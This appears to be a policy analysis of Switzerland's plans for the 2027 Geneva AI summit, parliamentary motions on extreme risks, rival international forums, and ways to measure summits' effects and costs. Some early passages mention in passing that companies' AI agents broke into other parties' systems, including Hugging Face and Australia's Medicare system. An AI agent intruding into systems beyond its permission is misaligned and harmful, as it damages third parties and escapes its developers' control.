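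The two priorities were essentially the same as in July. PCtipp's *Fabiola Gianotti wird KI-Delegierte des Bunderates für Geneva AI Summit 2027* reproduces the German text, in which the second priority now covers the "trustworthy and responsible" development and use of AI. The word "safe" is missing, though this may be only a difference of translation. The priority is arguably broader, since it now includes development as well as use. Nothing in the plan suggests that the break-ins had made safety more prominent. But the government had had less than four weeks since the first disclosure, and changing the priorities would have meant reopening a plan that several ministries had agreed on.

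### Rösti defends the plan

On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he agreed. Rösti spoke to a business audience in Bern a few days after such calls. According to Cash (2026), he still wanted the summit to make Switzerland more attractive to AI companies and to advance international cooperation, with as little regulation as possible.

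Blick (2026) asked Rösti whether the government was underestimating the danger. He replied that he didn't want to stifle innovation, and that too many rules could keep companies away from Switzerland. He thought the country's institutions and direct democracy could absorb risks without excessive regulation. He welcomed the companies' decision to slow down as a sign that they were protecting themselves, because a developer whose product does serious damage also ruins its reputation.

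His argument about reputation has some force, since the companies did change course after their failures became public. But by then their agents had attacked other people's systems, and Hugging Face had to deal with an intrusion it had done nothing to invite. A company that considers only its own losses will take too little care to protect others. The argument from direct democracy is weaker, because Swiss voters can decide how Swiss hospitals use AI but not how an American company tests its agents.

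Rösti had a better argument in July, when he said that the United States wouldn't wait for Swiss recommendations and then follow them. He estimated that the United States and China have about 90% of the world's AI capacity. A host with so little control over the technology may get more from a modest agreement than from rules that both countries ignore. He told the Bern audience that he wanted a joint declaration for the next summit, in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, to develop further. A Swiss minister can't guarantee that, because the Emirati government will write the 2028 agenda.

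### Parliament asks for extreme risks

On 2 October, members of the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, called for changes to the 2027 AI summit in Geneva (date confirmed by Schurter, 2026, *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*). Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that they came from all six parliamentary groups, including that of Rösti's own Swiss People's Party. They said that being a good host wasn't enough and asked for more resources and an explicit goal. According to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*, they also wanted extreme risks at the centre of the talks and verifiable results instead of non-binding statements of intent.

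Support from all six groups made it harder for Rösti to dismiss the demand as an attack by the opposition, though it doesn't mean that most of each group agreed. The timing suggests that the summer's incidents contributed to the demand, and Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party mentioned automated cyberattacks. But the reports don't quote any member citing a particular break-in, and a summit in their own country would have given the members a reason to make demands anyway.

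They made their request through motions, which instruct the Swiss government to act but become binding only if both chambers pass them. The government first says whether it supports a motion, and in November it gave different answers to two proposals about Geneva.

| | Government's August plan | Motions from all six groups | Separate treaty motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Innovation and trustworthy AI | Extreme risks of the most capable models | Severe risks of particularly capable AI |
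| Result sought | Partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches | Internationally coordinated minimum standards, with independent evaluation and verification | The start of a process towards a binding treaty |
| Government's position in November | Same motto and priorities | Ready to accept | Opposed |

Cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, a news agency report, provides the details of the all-party motions. The government gave no reason for accepting them. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, had proposed the treaty with 14 colleagues. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government partly shared their concern but rejected their motion.

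The two answers show that the government was willing to work for minimum standards on extreme risks, a subject Rösti had hoped would not dominate the summit, but not to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty. "Minimum standards" sounds a lot like the "minimal regulation" he had defended all summer, so he could support the motions without admitting that he had changed his mind.

Supporting the motions committed the government to little. They ask it to work actively towards standards at the summit, so it could comply even if the summit produced none. The request for more resources is a better test of its commitment, because the government had decided in 2025 that the summit should need no extra federal money. The reports of its support in November mention no new funding.

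### What has changed so far

Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who backed the motions, wrote in a column for Inside IT on 25 November that the government had hesitated at first but had since become keen on the summit and was speaking about it more ambitiously at public events. Andrey had an interest in showing that his motion had worked, but his account of the government's support matches the agency's.

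He describes a change of tone. The motto in his column is still the one from August, and he argues for replacing it with "Innovation through Trust", which suggests that he didn't yet have the programme he wanted. He also proposes that Switzerland's national cybersecurity testing institute become an independent tester of AI models, much as the country's Spiez laboratory tests chemical and biological agents. The motions also include a request for stronger technical infrastructure. Funding for a testing centre would be better evidence of the government's intentions than a new motto, and the government could provide it whatever happens in Geneva.

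The existing plan leaves room for a session on extreme risks, because "trust" could cover nearly anything. Rösti plans to invite the leaders of earlier host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours, and mostly ministers from everywhere else. Inviting ministers isn't much of an obstacle to such a session, because in Seoul they wrote much more specific language on severe risk than the leaders did.

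The motions call for Switzerland to support an international network that ensures shared safety standards and independent evaluation, but it isn't one of the ten members of the International Network. Joining would be an easy first step, and Switzerland needs to take it before it can lead on testing.

PCtipp's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe nimmt KI in den Fokus* describes a new cross-party group on AI with nearly 30 members from both chambers of the Swiss parliament. The group aims to combine innovation with responsible use, which is close to the government's motto, rather than focus on catastrophe. The software company Salesforce and an association of Swiss AI users support the group but have no vote in it, and they plan to contribute expertise and examples. Rösti can therefore find support in parliament for the August plan as it is.

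Australia's government changed course much faster after the Medicare breach. It was responsible for the system an agent had broken into, and it could announce a regulator without asking any other country. The Swiss government had suffered no such breach, and it needs dozens of governments to agree on a text.

### Other venues in 2026

Governments that didn't want to wait for the Geneva meeting, or to let Switzerland set the agenda, could take their proposals to another forum. Political scientists call this "forum shopping," meaning that a government chooses the body where it expects the best result.

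The United Nations offers the widest membership. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva in July, brought together several thousand people from over 170 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance*. The meeting fulfilled a promise in the Paris statement and signalled that countries without an AI industry would have a say. Its most concrete result so far is a coalition of 17 countries and several international organisations to protect children's rights in the age of AI. Switzerland hasn't joined because Minister Rösti wants to wait for his government's bill on online platforms.

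The incidents and the slowdown calls made the agenda of the UN's September meetings more urgent. *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert* (Reich, 2026) reported that 22 heads of state and government wanted stricter international oversight of the most capable AI, while critics warned that their plan would only look like a solution. Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council the next day. The 22 leaders signalled that advanced AI was again a concern for heads of government, as it had been when Sunak raised it in 2023, but so far they have only demanded stricter oversight.

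Germany preferred a smaller group. On 14 September a government spokesman favoured solutions within the G7, a group of large, rich democracies, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesregierung* (2026). The digital ministry pointed to Germany's newly founded AI safety institute. Germany took this position even though Rösti plans to include its chancellor among the leaders invited to Geneva, since the country borders Switzerland. The G7 would need the agreement of President Trump, who was meanwhile describing the safety concerns as a "conspiracy".

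Britain has more than one venue. Its technology secretary promised in April to work with other "middle powers" on AI security, and Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes China and India as well as the G7 countries, so an agreement there would cover more countries but be harder to negotiate. China has its own annual event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where in 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation. His proposal signalled that China wanted to found institutions as well as sign other countries' declarations.

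After Trump met President Xi in September, Axios reported that the United States and China would also set up a line for communicating about AI incidents and hold regular talks. The Americans called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement signals that the two largest AI powers are willing to discuss incidents directly, even though Trump opposes regulation, but its value depends on whether they use the line during the next break-in.

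### A stability board for technology

Most of these venues meet for a few days and then disperse. A standing board would have staff between meetings. One model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 governments created in 2009, after the banking crisis, to watch for risks to the world's financial system and coordinate national regulators. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but members agree to let one another review how well they carry them out. A similar global technology stability board could collect reports of AI incidents, compare national rules and publish which governments had fallen behind.

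Andrey wants Geneva to do for AI what Basel, where banking regulators meet, does for finance. This would suit Switzerland, which wants to keep international organisations in the country. Evan Solomon's proposed global AI safety board, which is still unfunded, is close to Andrey's idea.

In finance, governments built on an existing body in 2009 by expanding the Financial Stability Forum, which had brought regulators together for ten years. Those regulators could already order a bank to hold more capital. Most countries have no official with comparable powers over an AI developer, so a technology board would have fewer decisions to coordinate. The closest existing body for AI is the International Network, whose members mostly lack such powers too.

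### Dilution or progress

With more venues, officials have to travel more and read more drafts, so they can give each text less attention. The next UN Global Dialogue is due in the United States in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit, and AI for Good takes place in the same week as the summit. A large foreign ministry can send different people to each event, but a small one may have only one official working on AI, who will have to choose which drafts to read.

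On the other hand, separate venues let willing governments go ahead without reluctant ones that would weaken the text. The 17 countries in the children's coalition didn't have to wait for more than 150 others.

Whether this helps depends on who is left out. Suppose we score an agreement's strength from 0 to 10 and multiply by the share of the world's AI capacity it covers. An agreement with a strength of 2 scores 2 if everyone signs it. Rösti estimates that an agreement without the United States and China would cover about 10% of capacity, so even one with a strength of 10 would score only 1.

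This favours broad forums for rules about how developers build and test their models. It doesn't apply well to rules about which models a company may sell, because there a country's power comes from its customers. Few of the leading developers are based in the EU, but they must follow its rules to sell there. Governments can also warn each other about attacks or share test methods without including every AI power. A coalition of middle powers can therefore do useful work, as long as that work doesn't require control over laboratories in California or Hangzhou.

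The rival forums have probably done little harm to the Geneva summit so far, because none has produced an agreement on extreme risks that would make it redundant. They could even help the summit if the G7, the 22 leaders, or the Americans and Chinese agree on common rules for reporting AI incidents, because Swiss officials could put those rules into the draft declaration. The officials would need the wording by about the last week of May if they follow the French timetable.

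## What can be measured of the effect on attention, law and budgets

If Swiss officials get common reporting rules into the Geneva declaration, they can point to those rules as a result of the summit. Finding out whether the summit changed anything else requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, and the data for that comparison depend on the kind of effect.

| Effect | Data that would show it | What could mislead |
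|---|---|---|
| Attention: how much people discuss AI safety | Weekly counts of articles, searches and speeches, from months before the summit to months after | A big product launch or scandal in the same week |
| Opinion: what people think about it | The same questions before and after, in the host country and elsewhere | A single poll with nothing to compare it to |
| Policy: what governments decide | Laws, budgets and staff numbers, set against earlier plans | Announcements that ministers saved for the summit |
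| Conduct: what companies and agencies then do | Access for testers, delayed launches, incident reports | Published promises that nobody can check |

A forum can affect one of attention, law or budgets without affecting the others. A summit can get heavy newspaper coverage for a week without changing anyone's mind, and a government can fund a testing team that the public never hears about.

Claims about the AI summits often fail to separate their effects on attention, law and budgets. In a policy briefing, Velasco and colleagues wrote that the series had driven action by governments and industry, led certain countries to make AI governance a priority and empowered safety teams inside AI companies. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the briefing and may know of real cases, but the briefing doesn't compare these countries and companies with any that stayed away.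 A good start would be to compare the budget and headcount of one company's safety team before and after the Bletchley summit.

### News, searches and speeches

No published count of news stories, searches or parliamentary speeches about AI safety seems to run from well before one of the summits until interest had died down, so there is no figure for how high attention rose or how long it lasted. In *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, CSIS judged that Bletchley had brought long-term risks to the forefront of the safety discussion, which is plausible but was not based on measurement.

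A summit's effect on news coverage wouldn't be difficult to measure. Suppose newspapers run 40 articles a week on AI safety before a summit, 200 in the week of the summit and 120 in the week after. Coverage then peaks at five times its normal level, and half of the extra coverage disappears within a week.

*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) came closest to measuring a forum's effect on attention. The researchers collected 24,827 English-language articles from 703 outlets, dated from January 2018 to 18 November 2023, 16 days after the Bletchley summit ended. They used software to group the articles into 100 clusters by wording, then labelled each cluster by hand and charted the topics week by week. Articles on companies' products jumped in February 2023, when Google and Microsoft announced new chatbots. Articles on regulation and security jumped in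 the week of 7 May, just after the White House met the heads of large technology companies. The researchers do not single out a jump for Bletchley.

The summit may still have had an effect. The researchers searched for articles that mentioned large language models or named one, such as ChatGPT, so they would have missed a report on the summit that did neither. They also weren't looking for a summit effect.

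British outlets devoted 31% of their articles to regulation and security, compared with 22% in Australia. The summit probably doesn't explain the difference, because nearly all of the period covered came before it, and the share was even higher in Canada, at 35%, without any summit.

Other studies end too early to measure the effect of the Bletchley summit. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil that stops in September 2023. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion pieces on AI published up to 25 October 2023, a week before the summit. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces they found and politicians only 14, so the Swedish debate didn't depend on ministers to start.

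In the Swedish study, Bruinsma and colleagues recorded whether each article centred on concrete, short-term risks, on hypothetical or existential ones, or on no risk, and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022. If Bletchley drew more attention to long-term risks, the same classification should show a change in articles published afterwards. Sweden would be a good test because it endorsed the Bletchley Declaration only through the EU.

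Search figures need more care. Google Trends gives an index in which the busiest moment of the chosen period is 100, not the number of searches. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" on 5 June 2025. The index stayed high until 1 August and fell back the next day. None of the AI summits took place that summer. One contributor suggested that the cause was an EU consultation on the AI Act that opened on 6 June, but that doesn't explain the sudden end, which might be due to how Google collects the data. If the rise had followed a summit, many people would have attributed it to the summit.

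Counts of AI mentions in parliament depend heavily on the counting rules. For British debates, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted contributions that included the full phrase "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", but not those that used only the abbreviation "AI". HolonIQ's *Number of Mentions of AI in Legislative Proceedings by Country, 2016–22 (Sum)* (2023) reposts later figures from the same series, in which Britain leads 81 countries with 1,092 mentions over seven years.

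British politicians were already talking about AI more than politicians elsewhere before their government offered to host a summit, so interest in AI may have led to the summit as well as resulted from it. The Commons held a general debate on AI on 29 June 2023, a few weeks after Sunak announced the summit. Matt Warman, who opened the debate, found it extraordinary that there had never been one before, according to the House of Commons' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The announcement may have helped him get the debate, as may the release of ChatGPT.

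### Public opinion

British opinion changed in 2023, but before the summit. The polling company YouGov has asked Britons to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that 5% included robots or AI in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in mid-2023. The last poll came shortly after leading researchers signed the statement on extinction. Nuclear war was still far ahead, at 55%.

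Opinion barely moved after that. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, published in the week of the Bletchley summit, used a different question, about what first comes to mind when people hear about AI. Risks to humanity's survival came first for 18%, compared with 17% in May. Attitudes on every other question in the survey had also stayed much the same for six months. The government had promoted the summit for most of that time, so the publicity seems to have had little effect. The poll came too early to measure any effect of the meeting itself.

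YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) asked 1,989 US adults on 20 November about AI causing the end of the human race. Of these, 43% chose one of the first two answers, presumably the more worried ones. Without a matching poll from October, this result can't show whether concern changed.

The British government paid for a poll in nine countries ahead of Bletchley that could have served as a baseline. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reports widespread support for safety testing. Asking the same questions again a month later would have shown whether opinion moved more in Britain than in, say, Canada or Italy, but no such repeat seems to exist. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, so a real summit could do the same, at least for a while.

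### Laws and public money

The number of AI laws a country passes is weak evidence of the summits' effect. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the United States passed 25 national laws on AI between 2016 and 2025, more than any other G20 country, but it has never hosted one of the AI summits. Among the hosts, South Korea passed 17, France ten, Britain six and India one. In 2025, the year the US federal government declined to sign the Paris summit's statement, American states passed 150 AI laws, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

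Stanford HAI warns that the number of laws doesn't measure their significance, since one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The count also mixes subjects, and the American total includes a law against sharing intimate images without consent, which has little to do with what ministers discussed at Bletchley.

Britain started the series of summits, but the King's Speech, which sets out the government's planned laws, included no AI bill when it was delivered five days after the British summit. According to a UK Parliament transcript, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, confirmed to a committee that no such bill would come in that session and pointed to the government's investment in AI safety. In May 2026 an MP was still asking "Where is the Government's AI Bill?", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence*. In July a minister in the Lords answered a question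 about AI legislation by citing a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Hansard.

Hosting a safety summit did not quickly lead Britain to regulate AI. The summit could still have made a future law more likely, or ministers could have used the summit and the institute as reasons not to legislate.

Public spending is also hard to link to the summits. In 2024, the year after the Bletchley summit, Britain committed $454 million to public AI contracts, or 28% of its total for 2013–2024. But Germany, which hosted no summit, committed 40% of its total that year. Both figures cover all kinds of AI, from hospital software to defence, so they don't show what either government spent on safety. The budgets of the AI safety institutes are better evidence of that.

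### Why signatories would do more anyway

Hosts choose when to hold their summits. According to a UK Parliament transcript, a witness told a parliamentary committee that Sunak decided in the summer of 2023 to hold a summit because the technology was at an "inflection point" and developers would soon release new models. This was a good reason to hold the summit, but it also means that attention to AI safety would probably have kept rising in 2024 without the Bletchley meeting.

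President Biden's executive order on AI came out the same week as the UK's AI safety summit, and other governments were also acting at the time. *AI Safety* (2024), a critical essay, observes that the last two months of 2023 could have looked to an onlooker like a globally coordinated action. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any rise in government activity between October and December was due to the summit and how much to the order.

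Ministers also hold announcements back for summits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which is favourable to the summits, lists providing a "hook" for state announcements as one of their purposes. Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* reports an announcement that Donelan made on the second day of the Seoul summit. Applications for the first round of grants did not open until October. A count of announcements would therefore peak in May, long before any grants were paid.

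Effects can also come before the event. Companies published safety policies at the host's request before Bletchley, for example. A researcher who compared October 2023 with December would count those policies in the baseline and so underestimate the summit's effect.

The biggest difficulty in measuring a summit's effect is that governments choose whether to sign its declaration. In a hypothetical group of 100 governments, 40 are eager to work on AI safety and 60 are not. Half of the eager governments and a tenth of the others will found an institute within two years, with or without a summit. Eager governments are more likely to sign, so signatories will probably found institutes at a higher rate than non-signatories, even though signing has no effect.

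| Governments | Number | Found an institute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, signed | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Eager, didn't sign | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Not eager, signed | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Not eager, didn't sign | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| All signatories | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| All non-signatories | 60 | 10 | 17% |

In this example, signatories set up institutes more than twice as often as non-signatories, even though the summit had no effect. The difference disappears when signatories are compared only with non-signatories that were equally eager. Researchers can't observe a real government's eagerness directly, so they have to use substitutes such as earlier spending on AI safety. If the substitutes are poor, part of the false effect will remain.

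Political scientists have had the same argument about treaties. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments which accepted the International Monetary Fund's rules on open currency payments mostly kept to them. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that the rules had mainly screened for governments that would have behaved that way anyway, rather than constraining those that joined. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched signatories with similar non-signatories and still found that signing had an effect. Researchers disagreed about this binding rule even with decades of data, so a quick answer about a non-binding declaration from 2023 is unlikely.

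### What a better study would need

The most useful evidence is a dated internal government document. If officials had drafted a budget request for an institute before anyone invited them to a summit, they can't have got the idea from the summit, though it may have helped them get the money. A memo in which an official wrote "we need something to announce in Seoul" would suggest that the summit prompted the request. The nearest public example is the Australian briefing on its institute, but the cabinet material has been removed. Officials usually release such papers only when someone asks, so researchers should request them from several governments, including some that decided against an institute.

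Comparing signatories with non-signatories can help separate a summit's effect from changes that would have happened anyway, if the two groups are similar in wealth, AI research and earlier policy. The usual method subtracts the change among non-signatories from the change among signatories. If the share of countries with an AI safety institute rises from 10% to 40% among signatories and from 5% to 25% among similar non-signatories, the estimated effect is (40 − 10) − (25 − 5) = 10 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount and that non-signatories learned nothing from the summit. The second assumption is doubtful when the summit was widely reported.

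A researcher can check the first assumption by looking at something the summit shouldn't affect. If signatories also created more cybersecurity centres or biotechnology agencies over the same years, they probably just create more institutions of every kind.

Several months before the Geneva summit, each government could tell an independent body, in confidence, what it already planned to fund by 2029. Nothing on that list would count as a result of the summit. Some governments might leave plans out so they could present them as new later, but an auditor with access to draft budgets would catch much of this. Independent forecasters could also publish how likely they think each government is to found an institute. If they expected six out of 20 governments to do so and nine did, the three additional institutes would be worth investigating, though something other than the summit might explain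 them. For example, a forecast from June 2026 would have missed the Hugging Face attack and everything that followed from it.

A host could also run a small experiment. Suppose officials from 80 governments applied for 40 places on a training course attached to the summit, and the host drew lots. The lottery would split eager governments about evenly between the two groups. If a fifth of all governments would found an institute without the course, the gap between the groups would need to exceed about 18 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The experiment could therefore detect a large effect but would probably miss a small one, and there aren't enough governments to make it much more precise.

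### What older summits can teach

Researchers have much better data on climate conferences than on AI safety forums. In *What drives media attention for climate change?*, Mike Schäfer, Ana Ivanova and Andreas Schmidt (2014) counted newspaper articles in Australia, Germany and India from 1996 to 2010. International summits and campaigns by non-governmental organisations influenced the amount of coverage more than the weather did, so a summit can increase news coverage of its subject.

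The method works partly because the UN holds its climate conferences on a regular schedule, whether or not climate change is in the news. There have been only four AI summits, and most were held when it suited the host. Geneva suits the method slightly better, because the Swiss tied its date to another conference and announced it before the July incidents.

News coverage doesn't necessarily mobilise people. For *The appeasement effect of a United Nations climate summit on the German public* (2017), Michael Brüggemann and colleagues surveyed the same 1,121 Germans before, during and after the 2015 climate summit in Paris. People learned a few facts about the conference and trusted global climate policy a little more, but they became less keen for Germany to take a leading role and no more likely to act themselves. An AI summit could reassure people in the same way, which would be a setback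 for campaigners who hope it will create pressure for laws. The comparison is limited because Germans had heard about climate conferences for twenty years, while most people have never heard of the International Network.

Management scholars study "field-configuring events", gatherings where people from different organisations meet briefly and leave with a new idea of what their field is and who matters in it. Raghu Garud (2008) traced how conferences on cochlear implants, which give deaf people a sense of hearing, helped settle a contest between two designs. The Bletchley summit fits this pattern quite well, because it helped make the "AI safety institute" a recognised kind of organisation that other governments could copy.

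Elke Schüßler, Charles-Clemens Rüling and Bettina Wittneben (2014) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *On Melting Summits*. They studied many years of UN climate talks, comparing routine conferences with high-stakes ones such as Copenhagen in 2009. As more people came and more issues joined the agenda, the conferences became better at keeping the process going than at changing anything. The AI summit series has grown even faster. But climate negotiators need nearly every country to agree on a treaty text, while an AI summit can produce a company pledge or a joint test with a few willing participants. The warning therefore applies more to the summits' declarations than to pledges or joint tests.

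The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 are the most encouraging comparison. Leaders brought national pledges to protect or give up material that terrorists could use in a bomb. Michelle Cann, Kelsey Davenport and Margaret Balza counted 67 pledges by 30 governments at the first meeting in *The Nuclear Security Summit* (2012), and judged that governments had completed about 80% of them within two years. Ukraine, for example, promised to remove its highly enriched uranium by the next summit and sent away the last of it in March 2012, days before that summit opened.

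The nuclear security summits probably sped up some removals of highly enriched uranium and gave countries an audience for others, but they weren't the only cause. The United States had run a programme to collect such material since 2004, and Chile's left the country in March 2010, a month before the first summit. Pledges about AI are harder to keep and check. Inspectors can weigh uranium, most of it belonged to governments or institutions they controlled, and a country that has given it up can't easily get it back. The leading AI models belong to companies, anyone who obtains the weights can copy them, and a testing institute can lose its funding in a later budget.

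For general economic summits, the G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto selects priority commitments and gives each member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It converts the average score s into a percentage with the formula

50 × (s + 1)

Since 2008, G20 members have averaged roughly 0.4 for keeping their summit promises, on a scale from −1 to +1. That converts to 70%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a government that only half kept every promise would still get 50%. The same scoring would be difficult to apply to the Bletchley Declaration because it repeatedly uses the phrase "as appropriate".

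High compliance can also mean that the promises were easy, so a series of summits with 50% compliance on hard promises could achieve more than one with 90% on easy ones. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996) that governments often keep agreements because they require little more than the governments would have done anyway. The same may be true of the company pledges from Seoul, since three of the developers had already published the kind of document they promised.

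### What the summits cost

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology spent £27.7 million on the Bletchley summit in the 2023–24 financial year, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom-of-information request. That is more than three times the £8.5 million it later offered in Systemic AI Safety Grants. At the exchange rate of the time, it was about A$53 million, enough to fund Australia's institute for roughly seven years.

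The department's figure comes to about 30 million Swiss francs, which isn't the whole cost. Swiss officials estimated 43 million for the same summit, and the difference may be policing and other departments' spending. Security can be the largest item. Canada's parliamentary budget officer estimated that planned security for the 2010 G8 and G20 summits would cost about C$930 million.

Officials' time rarely appears in these totals. *Scaling the summit*, by the British government body FCDO Services, describes how its head of sustainability volunteered to help at Bletchley. Other governments' work doesn't appear in the host's accounts. If each of the 28 countries that signed the declaration had two officials working on it full time for three months, that would total 14 person-years. These staffing figures are a guess, but the officials involved were probably among the few in each government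 who understood the subject, and they could have been writing test standards or a bill instead.

Whether the summit was worth its cost depends on how much more likely it made useful results. If Britain valued a competent testing institute in another country at £100 million, spending £27.7 million on the summit for that purpose alone would make sense only if it raised the chance of the institute's creation by at least 28 percentage points. Raising the chances of six such institutes by five points each would also justify the cost. An effect that small would be almost impossible to detect in any one country, so a host can have good reasons to hold a summit even if it can never prove that the summit worked.
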